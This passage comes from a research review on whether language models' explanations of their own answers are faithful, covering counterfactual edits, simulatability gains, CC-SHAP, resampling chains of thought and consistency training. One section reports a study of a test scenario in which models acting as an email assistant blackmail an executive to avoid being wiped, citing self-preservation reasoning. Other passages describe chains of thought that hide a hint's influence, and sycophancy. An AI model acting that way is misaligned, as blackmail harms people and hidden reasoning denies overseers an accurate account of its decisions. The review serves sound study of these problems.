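The researchers changed a client field by replacing it with the most different valid value. For example, the youngest age group became the oldest. To test sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 fields with "[UNKNOWN]". In the risk task, they deleted passages. For each response, they then computed the rank correlation between the stated order of the three factors and their measured scores. With three factors and no ties, this correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping just two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers it to 0.5.

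| Model | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
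| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Pawar and colleagues count eight models, but four of them are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. Counting GPT-5.4 once changes the averages only slightly, to 0.345, 0.304, 0.439 and 0.594. All the averages are positive, so the stated order carries some information, but it is far from a reliable ranking. A model that does well on one task or criterion may also do poorly on another.

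The lists also left out influential factors. In 57.6 per cent of advisor responses, at least one uncited factor had a higher necessity score than the lowest-scoring of the three cited factors. The same was true of sufficiency scores in 58.1 per cent of responses. The figures were lower in the risk task, at 25.8 per cent for necessity and 8.9 per cent for sufficiency, but each prompt there contained at most four risky passages, which left few factors uncited.

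The advisor figures make the explanations look worse than they were. Each response cited three factors and left out fifteen, and with only three trials behind each score, at least one of the fifteen can easily score higher than the weakest of the three by chance. The cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited factors in each response, picked with hindsight. So the models' lists were about as good as the best lists that could be made from the factors they left out. However, the models had claimed to list the three most influential factors, and they did not.

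By one criterion, GPT-5.4 chose which factors to cite better when it reasoned more. The share of advisor responses that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76 per cent with no reasoning to 40 per cent with high reasoning. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

The factors models cite most often can also differ from those that most affect their output. In the risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice scored higher on both criteria, so a reviewer who relied on the explanations would focus on the wrong passages.

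### Steadier explanations from a fixed list

Before the main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for the three factors. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words, and the last gave it a fixed list of names, either the 18 client fields or the eight kinds of risk. They measured *positional instability*, the share of the three positions whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. Compared with an otherwise matched prompt, the fixed list reduced instability from 0.929 to 0.235 for advisors and from 0.858 to 0.240 for risks.

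Part of this drop comes from how instability is measured. With free wording, "age" and "the client's age" count as different, so a model's text could change at nearly every position while the factors stayed the same. A short list also makes chance matches more common. But even if the whole drop reflected steadier judgement, it would not show whether the factors were right. A model that answered "financial goals, age, investible assets" for every client would have an instability of zero. The explanations that scored 0.349 and 0.354 for advisors came from this same, more stable format.

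Agreement between models was no better as a guide. GPT-5.4's four settings largely cited the same client fields, with an overlap of 0.827 and an agreement of 0.936 on the order of shared fields, but their correlations with measured influence in the same task ranged from only 0.194 to 0.515. The researchers also tried four prompts that added a procedure for building or checking the explanation. One of these, which they call self-consistency ensembling, relies on agreement itself. None of the four consistently brought the stated ranking closer to the necessity scores.

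### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An imperfect explanation may still be worth having. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the description of another patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

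$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they remove a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets on health, income and business. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is a substantial effect, and the study used newer models and more natural changes to the input than most hint experiments do.

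But much of the benefit doesn't depend on a model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and for the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points, so roughly nine tenths of the gain remained. A sound argument for a diagnosis helps predict how a competent model will diagnose the next patient, whichever model wrote it. The remaining tenth or so suggests self-knowledge. It is small, but it appeared in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models don't reason before they answer.

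Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Resampling the first dilemma would probably have produced the same principle repeatedly, but only the swap tests whether the model follows it. Gains on such moral dilemmas averaged 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent on questions about diabetes.

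A model's inconsistency limits how predictable it can be. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B's answers repeatedly and estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8 per cent. The actual gain was 35.6 per cent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

They also argue that planted hints will become useless as a test because they will stop changing the answers of better models. But in open-weight models, Young's five written hints still changed the answer in about a third of runs.

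### Letting the model choose the edit

A tester can ask the model for a prediction directly instead of deriving one from an explanation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had a model classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change its own classification, and then classify the edited text. The edit was correct if the classification changed. The ten models were from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which the second may or may not follow from the first.

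Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. At that rate, the roughly six doublings from 1 to 70 billion parameters add more than 70 points, so the trend must flatten soon after 70 billion. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own measure, which rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

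The larger models' edits also fell more often on words that human readers had marked as the evidence for the classification. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked for that evidence before asking for the edits, the edits became smaller and closer to the human markings but changed the model's classification less often. The extra step made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so a person comparing the two sets by eye would have preferred the less faithful one.

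Success on this test is good evidence that the model can predict its own behaviour, but weaker evidence about what its original decision was based on. Replacing "boring" with "great" in a review may change the model's classification from negative to positive even if the model had based its first classification on some other word.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

All these tests compare a model's outputs under different conditions, and none examines the process that produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests therefore measure the consistency of a model's outputs and not faithfulness. (They call this "self-consistency", which is different from the share of samples that give the most common answer.) A model could use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and its answers and explanations could still match because it learned both from people whose answers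 fit their reasons. On this view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

The researchers support the argument by running existing tests on the same eleven open models and five tasks, with widely differing results. For Llama 2 7B on one task, 1 per cent of the chains of thought counted as faithful under the planted-hint test, compared with 47 to 58 per cent under the tests that shorten or corrupt the chain. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 100 per cent on the planted-hint test and 0 per cent on early answering because it ignored every change, which the first test counts as faithful and the second as unfaithful. Results also varied noticeably across three runs of the tests, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

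Because the tests give diverging results, no single score can be treated as the level of a model's faithfulness. Some of the tests may still measure faithfulness. Necessity and sufficiency also diverge, yet each describes a different way a factor can matter.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that they think gets a step closer to the model's workings. *CC-SHAP* checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same words of the input:

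1. Hide different combinations of input tokens and record how the probability of the answer changes. From these changes, the SHAP method calculates a contribution $\phi_j$ for each token $j$, which is positive if the token makes the answer more likely.
2. Divide each contribution by the total size of all of them, $r_j = \phi_j / \sum_i |\phi_i|$, so that only the proportions matter.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
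4. Compute the cosine similarity between the list for the answer and the list for the explanation. The result is between −1 and 1.

Suppose "17", "11", "fewer" and "peaches" contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 to a model's answer to the peaches question, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 to its explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.98. If the model had instead recalled a memorized answer mainly from the word "peaches", with contributions to the answer of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.8, the score would drop to 0.16. CC-SHAP might therefore expose a memorized answer that repeated sampling never would, provided that the recall depended on different words than the explanation did.

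The average CC-SHAP scores in the experiments were between −0.37 and 0.35, so the models often used the input quite differently when answering and when explaining. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training. Scores hardly varied between runs, because the contributions stayed almost the same when the wording of the explanation changed. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per question and needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

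Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, measures consistency, not faithfulness. It measures which words matter but not what the model does with them. A model that subtracts 11 from 17 and then explains that it added them relies on the same words both times. CC-SHAP also does not measure what the explanation says. If a professor's opinion shapes both the answer and the explanation, the score can be high even if the explanation never mentions the professor.

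### Can an explanation be faithful if it omits the hint?

That last case does occur. Zaman and Srivastava examined chains of thought that followed a hint without mentioning it, and distinguished two ways the hint could raise the probability of the hinted answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be that probability given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain written in response to it. The direct effect, $p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$, is the change from adding the hint to the question while keeping the original chain. The indirect effect, $p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$, is the change from switching to the chain written with the hint while leaving the hint out of the question.

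For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The chain therefore carried part of the professor's influence without naming the professor, rather than only justifying an answer the model had already settled on. Zaman and Srivastava also replaced such chains with three dots, which changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings. In another test, they changed the model itself by making it unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one small Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

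They argue that explanations like these can be faithful even when they omit the hint, and they are right that the omission doesn't make every step false. But a chain of thought can help produce an answer and still leave out why the reasoning went the way it did. In the loan example, the sentence about creditworthiness may well have led to the approval. An auditor needs to know why the model wrote that sentence for one applicant and not the other, and calling the explanation incomplete instead of unfaithful doesn't answer that.

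### Separating the effect of an edit from noise

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues are sceptical of faithfulness tests for a different reason. Testers who edit the input assume that a changed answer shows how important the edited part was. Language models break this assumption because they give different answers to identical prompts and react to changes that should be irrelevant, such as a missing comma. They may also give the same answer after a substantial edit, for example by still classing a review as negative after the tester has removed every negative word, because they fall back on what they learned in training. Edited text can also look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

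Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they are *actionable*, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A doctor could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis and check them against the evidence, as they would a colleague's opinion. This makes sense when the reader knows enough to check the reasons. It doesn't replace tests of faithfulness, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They also doubt that models have any access to the processes behind their answers. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, which is some evidence against the strongest form of that doubt.

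Repeated sampling can address their objections about noise. A tester can measure how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same, or when only its wording changes, and subtract that rate from how often the answer changes after the edit. If a recommendation changes in 40 per cent of trials when the client's age changes and in 15 per cent when nothing does, age accounts for about 25 percentage points.

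When Pawar and colleagues replaced the risk in a prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had cited first with a different kind of risk, the rating changed in 70.6 per cent of trials. As a control, they replaced it with another passage expressing the same kind of risk, and the rating still changed in 31.1 per cent. The kind of risk therefore accounted for about 40 percentage points, a little over half of its necessity score.

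## Why do explanations differ from one sample to the next?

Explanations can fail to match for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. For example, the match function may be wrong, or the model may actually have reached the same answer in two different ways. The table lists six causes of disagreement and a check to identify each one. The examples come from the peaches question, in which Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven.

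| Cause | Example | Check | Does it count against the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words for one reason | "Steven has 11 more" and "Jake is 11 short of Steven" | Reword one explanation by hand and see how far the agreement score falls | No |
| Match function error | Two equivalent steps score 0.69 when the cut-off is 0.7 | Have people judge some of the pairs | No |
| Several sufficient reasons | The options are 28 and 6. One sample adds 11 to 17, and another rules out 6 because Steven has more than 17 | Keep only the facts that each explanation uses, and ask again | Only if it claims to give the sole reason |
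| Changed answer | One sample answers 28, another 6 | Compare only samples with the same answer | It counts against the answer first |
| Sensitivity to wording | The model adds when the question says "fewer" and subtracts when it says "less" | Compare agreement across repeats with agreement across paraphrases | Yes, because the explanation omits something that mattered |
| A different path | One sample adds 11 to 17, another solves $s - 11 = 17$ | Regenerate the text from the point where the two diverge | No, each may be true of its own sample |

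### Room for more than one good answer

In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, a person and four language models answered questions about a published simulation of shop staff. When asked why the simulation's designers had not used certain data, the person wrote that the question did not apply because they had used data wherever it existed. DeepSeek wrote that it did not apply because it depended on an earlier question that did not apply either. The researchers treat the two replies as the same content in different words. The average cosine similarity between the person's answers and the models' was only 0.497, which the researchers attribute largely to style. Cosine similarity alone can't confirm this, so someone has to read the paired answers.

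In the eight repeated runs with DeepSeek, answers varied more when a question called for interpretation. The average similarity was 0.750 for descriptive questions, 0.551 for the 13 questions about why the designers had made a choice, and 0.586 for five questions that called for a judgement of the paper's reporting. Comparisons between the four models showed almost the same gap, with 0.666 for descriptive questions and 0.474 for explanatory ones. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from the questions, not from any one model.

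The answer to a descriptive question is usually in one identifiable passage, but an explanation has to be put together from several. Asked how data had shaped the simulation, DeepSeek and Claude wrote that the designers had used a simple probability distribution because they had few measurements. Gemini wrote that early results had not matched the shop's real performance, so the designers had let staff swap roles. Both accounts can be true, but an agreement score would count them as different. The same can happen between two runs of one model.

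Answers were least similar when the question was why the designers had left something out or not used it. The researchers suggest that papers are often vague on such points, in which case disagreement between runs is a useful sign that the source doesn't contain the answer. This evidence comes from a single paper and concerns the designers' reasons, not the model's own. It shows that interpretation varies more than description, but it doesn't show how much a model's accounts of itself vary.

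### When the answer changes

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decide whether to interview the candidate. They picked eight prompts on which the decision varied from sample to sample. On average, the model chose to interview 46.3 per cent of the time, so two samples for the same prompt would reach opposite decisions in about 45 per cent of cases. In those cases the explanations would have to differ, because one would argue for an interview and the other against.

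Comparing only samples with the same decision removes this effect. If the decision is yes in 9 of 20 samples and no in 11, 91 of the 190 pairs remain, and any disagreement within them is about the reasons. But this comparison leaves out changes in the decision itself, which a candidate would care about most. An experimenter should therefore report both how often the decision changes and how well the explanations agree when it doesn't.

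### When the wording changes

Repeating a prompt can't reveal sensitivity to wording, because the wording stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* tests this sensitivity by varying the wording and using deterministic decoding to remove variation from sampling. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, following tips such as reordering the clauses or adopting a polite tone. The researchers discarded paraphrases that failed checks by GPT-4.1-mini and an entailment model, and 13 models answered the rest.

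The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions where the original wording produces a different result from the most common one across paraphrases. A stricter measure is the share of questions whose paraphrases produce at least two different results. The table shows both for four of the models, along with the change in accuracy when the most common result replaces the original one.

| Questions and model | Change in accuracy, points | Mismatch rate, % | Questions with conflicting results, % |
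|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | −1.2 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | −0.3 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.0 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 32B | −2.8 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | −0.8 | 2.9 | 16.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3 1.7B | −1.7 | 11.4 | 31.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3 32B | −1.9 | 4.1 | 16.5 |

The smallest Qwen model in the table had the same accuracy on the original and paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, although the result changed on nearly a quarter of them, because it gained as many right answers as it lost. Across all models and question sets, the mismatch rate reached 23 per cent and the share of questions with conflicting results reached 47 per cent. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that wrote a long chain of thought first were more consistent. Memorized benchmark questions can't account for all of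 this, because models often failed on the original wording and succeeded on a paraphrase.

Some of the conflicts on GSM8K probably come from faulty paraphrases, since a single one is enough to create a conflict. Human judges disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6 per cent of the pairs they examined. Each question had 8.4 paraphrases on average, so if every disagreement meant that the paraphrase had changed the question, and these faulty paraphrases were spread at random, nearly half the questions would have had at least one.

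The mismatch rate is less vulnerable because it depends on the most common result. But when the researchers also required GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase, the rate fell from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. It stayed at about 12.7 per cent for GPT-3.5. Sensitivity to wording therefore looks real in weak models, but in strong models a good part of the measured effect on school mathematics came from paraphrases that GPT-5 rejected. The rounding that makes hosted models vary at temperature 0 may also have contributed a little. The researchers could measure this by asking each original question twice.

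The study tested answers rather than explanations, but its results matter for both, because a model that answers correctly only under one wording will rarely give that wording as a reason.

### Regenerating a chain of thought from the middle

Two chains of thought may be identical for nine sentences and diverge at the tenth. Macar and colleagues use this branching to measure a sentence's effect. They delete a chosen sentence and everything after it, then have the model continue from that point 100 times. They discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning and count how often the rest reach each outcome. If the outcomes are much the same as when the sentence was present, it had little effect.

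Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario devised by Anthropic researchers. A model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional firm. The emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, will wipe Alex at 5pm and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair. Macar's team collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the sentences into types, such as self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival"), finding leverage and making a plan.

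A deleted idea often comes back. If the program deletes a sentence about survival at position 10 and the model writes a similar one at position 14, the first deletion has tested very little. So the program searches each continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two are close enough, it deletes the text from the new sentence onward and regenerates. The *resilience* of a sentence is the number of deletions its idea survives. An idea that returns at position 14, returns again at position 20 and then disappears has a resilience of 2.

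Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. To measure their effect, Macar and colleagues kept only continuations in which the idea never returned, and compared the outcomes with those of chains that contained it:

$$D = \sum_o p(o)\,\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

Here $p(o)$ is the share of continuations with outcome $o$ when the idea is absent, and $q(o)$ is the share when the sentence is present. This measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. For self-preservation sentences it was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each about equally likely, this would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding self-preservation sentences to a chain also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

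Sentences that made a plan had the largest effect. This is partly true by construction, because a chain that never again mentions anything like threatening Johnson usually leads to something other than blackmail. The small effect of the survival sentences is more informative. The models mostly went on to the same outcomes without "My primary goal is survival", although a reader would naturally take that sentence as the reason for the blackmail.

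Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not conclude that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. They examine only the text of the chain. The prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A concern for survival could therefore influence the chain even if no sentence expresses it.

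The result shows a weakness in agreement measures that count every step equally, as CoTA does. CoTA falls if one chain mentions survival and another doesn't, even though the sentence mentioning it may have had almost no effect. If twenty chains all mention survival, they agree on a reason that may have had little effect. Weighting each step by its measured effect would address both problems, but measuring the effects in a chain of 50 sentences takes 5,000 continuations, at 100 per sentence.

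The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on who writes it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts about whether it was ethical. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. The effects were much larger when they sampled the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and in some cases blackmail disappeared. On mathematics problems, however, the models ignored handwritten sentences less often (9.2 per cent of the time) than resampled ones (32.3 per cent). Editing a chain by hand may therefore understate how much a decision depends on the chain, but may not do so for a calculation.

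### Why one chain is too little evidence

When a model answers in one word without reasoning first, the same prompt leads to the same calculation every time (apart from rounding), and only the choice of word is random. With a chain of thought, every run is a different calculation. Macar and colleagues argue that studying a single chain is inadequate. It shows one route to an answer, but not how often the model takes that route or whether any sentence in it affected the answer.

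Macar and colleagues' résumé experiment shows how misleading a single chain can be. Of the chains that contained "Therefore, the answer is no", 99 per cent ended in a rejection, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. By contrast, some version of "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes on all eight résumés, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points, even though it contains no information about the candidate. Macar and colleagues suggest that it lowers the standard for a yes by emphasising that the decision is only about an interview, not a job.

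Some influences only become visible across hundreds of chains of thought, because each sentence would look ordinary in a single chain. When the same résumé had a stereotypically Black female name instead of a White male one, the model wrote certain sentences more often and others less. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

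A professor's hint about a multiple-choice question had a similar effect. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied increasingly long parts of them into a prompt with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was included, usually without a jump at any one sentence. In their full collection of chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. Someone comparing two chains that followed the hint might find nothing suspicious in any single step.

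Variation among chains of thought is therefore not a defect in itself. If a model solves a problem by addition in half its runs and with an equation in the other half, the same explanation for every run would be wrong for half of those runs.

This defence does not cover reasons given after the answer. Suppose a model with no hidden thinking writes "28" and then explains itself. In every sample, the probability of "28" came from the same calculation on the same prompt, so if the reasons conflict, they can't all describe that calculation correctly. This disagreement counts against the explanations, and an experimenter can isolate it by fixing the answer and resampling only the reasons. The defence also doesn't justify the decisions being explained. If a random draw decides whether a candidate gets an interview, the candidate has good grounds for complaint, even if the explanation describes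 exactly how the draw turned out.

### Variation from the explaining procedure

When a separate program calculates the explanation, as with SHAP, researchers can keep the model fixed and see what still varies. Hwang, Lee and colleagues did this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) with models that predict outcomes such as credit risk. In one example, a model denies a loan to an applicant called Alice. Two SHAP runs on the same model, application and prediction give different top three factors: credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length in the first run, and savings, current account status and credit history in the second.

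SHAP measures how much a factor matters by replacing its value with values from other people's records. Using every record is slow, so programs commonly draw a sample of about 100, and a different sample gives slightly different contributions. These small changes can reorder factors of similar size. For example, if savings and credit history contribute 0.081 and 0.079 in one run and 0.079 and 0.081 in the next, credit history replaces savings as the top factor even though each contribution changed by only 0.002.

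In one large credit dataset, with a neural network as the model, the top factor differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. An improved way of choosing the records reduced this only to 32.0 per cent. On two smaller datasets, the usual top factor kept its place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on small datasets, and less on large ones.

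A developer can make SHAP much steadier by replacing the random records with a fixed summary of the data, but the explanations may then differ more from those calculated from all the records. Hwang and colleagues measured this difference in the top three factors for a decision tree trained on the large credit dataset. It exceeded their baseline in 89 per cent of comparisons with the summary, and in only 6 per cent with random records. They point out that a summary technically defines a different quantity, so not all of this difference is error. Still, a user who chose the procedure whose runs agreed best would have chosen the one whose explanations differed most from those based on all the records.

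Sampling can also affect an explanation's score, even when its wording barely changes. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied automated descriptions of *features*, which are patterns in a language model's internal activity that become active on certain texts. One language model reads examples of those texts and describes what they have in common. Another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

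For one feature of Pythia-160M, a small open model, five random draws of example texts led to nearly identical descriptions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.964, but the descriptions' scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the spread to the texts used for testing, since the feature was the same and its description barely changed. A second kind of score, based on sorting whole passages into active and inactive, was 0.650 for all five descriptions.

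Across about 240 features, the mean correlation score was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. Independent noise in individual features would move such an average by only a few hundredths, so something common to the whole draw must have changed. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that the descriptions in the second draw were useless.

In the same experiments, rewording alone lowered measured similarity. Paraphrases of the same description had an average similarity of 0.942, compared with 0.892 for descriptions based on different draws. Wording could therefore account for more than half of the second figure's shortfall from 1. Paraphrasing also left the correlation scores largely unchanged when the test texts stayed the same, as one would expect if the paraphrases gave the same reason in different words.

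Explanations can also vary when the method that produces them has no randomness. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a small text classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. They kept copies that were equally accurate and chose texts on which all of them agreed. They then applied a method that always gives the same explanation for the same model and text, so any remaining differences came from the models. If a company updates a hosted model between two samples, explanations could vary in the same way, so experimenters should record the model version with each sample.

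How much the explanations differed depended on what the copies had learned. When every text contained either "John" or "James", nearly all the copies' explanations identified the name as the reason. When Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with random words, the only sign of the second class was that "John" was missing. The method can give weight only to words that are present, so it could not show this absence. For the second class, the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. A language model that must name the three most important words in a question could face the same difficulty if its real reason is something the question leaves out.

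## Does training for consistency make explanations more reliable?

Training can remove much of the variation among a model's explanations. What the model learns depends on what the training compares each explanation with, but a model could meet any of the usual targets without its explanations becoming more faithful.

| Training target | What it could improve | How a model could meet it without faithfulness |
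|---|---|---|
| The same explanation across samples and paraphrases | Sensitivity to wording | Give a stock explanation, such as "I weighed all the facts in the question" |
| Explanations that fit the model's behaviour | Predictions of what the model will do | Make claims too vague or too narrow to fail, or change the behaviour to suit the words |
| Explanations that fit an outside measure of which inputs mattered | Omissions and irrelevant reasons | Learn the quirks of that measure |

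Of the three training targets, agreement across samples is the easiest to meet without giving reliable explanations. The model that memorized the answer to the peaches question would need no training to meet it, because its explanations already match. The main experiments, from 2025 and 2026, use the other two targets.

### The case for optimizing consistency

Ordinary training scores each output separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this misses faults that appear only when outputs are compared. For example, a model may give one answer to a neutral question and another when the user mentions a preference, and each answer may look reasonable alone. They propose training with a *consistency function*, which takes several prompts and the model's outputs and returns a higher score if the outputs fit together.

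Training for consistency often doesn't require known correct answers. This matters for explanations because nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, but a developer can sample as much of the model's behaviour as they like and compare the explanations with it. Pres, Li and colleagues also argue that language models can judge whether two outputs are consistent, because this is easier than producing two consistent outputs.

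The paper acknowledges that a model might satisfy the function in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and that consistency may make the model somewhat less capable. It suggests combining this training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific outputs. Making outputs match also doesn't determine which output the others should match. The paper cites an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training could amplify *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

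### How Self-CTRL works

Several of the same researchers put the idea into practice in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model stated that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but it then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers.

Self-CTRL uses *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. To train explanations, it takes four steps:

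1. Pair two prompts: a specific request, and a general question about how the model handles requests of that kind.
2. Take the model's most likely response to the request, and separately sample several explanations in reply to the general question. The model sees neither output when it writes the other.
3. Have a judge or a program score each explanation for how well it fits the response.
4. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average scores become more likely.

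To train behaviour instead, the program samples several responses and scores them against the model's most likely explanation. The developer chooses the balance with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. With $\lambda = 0$, training changes only the explanations, and with $\lambda = 1$, it changes only the behaviour. For example, if a model says it refuses a certain request but in fact complies, training with $\lambda = 0$ would make the description more accurate, while training with $\lambda = 1$ would make the model refuse.

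### Stating the bias of a coin

In the first experiment, which can be scored exactly, Pres and colleagues trained the model to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads between 10 and 90 per cent. For 50 of the coins, they also trained it to state that chance. They then used Self-CTRL to train the explanations for 40 of the other 50 and kept the remaining ten for testing.

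If the model writes $h$ heads and $t$ tails for a coin and states that the chance of heads is $p$, the score is

$$\phi = \frac{h\log p + t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

If the model wrote 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated chance of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.3 scores −0.95. The score is highest when the stated chance equals the share of heads the model wrote.

The researchers measured the match with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no more accurate than giving the average for every coin. $R^2$ rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins, and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten that Self-CTRL never used. A model trained directly on the true chances for the other 90 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten.

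Ten coins make a small test, but the model could not have produced this result by giving the same answer for every coin, because the coins differ. The model seems to have become better at reporting its own tendencies, including some it had not practiced reporting, but its reports don't describe how it produces them.

### Predicting refusals

In the second experiment, the explanation is a rule of two or three sentences about what the model will and won't write for a kind of request, such as one involving privacy. No formula can score such a rule, so eight copies of the same Llama model acted as a jury, each told to judge from a different ethical position. The score was the average probability they gave that the response followed the rule. The researchers expected the jurors to agree more when the rule was precise than when it was vague.

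Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash provided an outside check in two ways. It read a rule and wrote requests that the tested model should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. It also predicted the tested model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. Comparing the two sets of predictions gives the normalized simulatability gain used by Mayne and colleagues.

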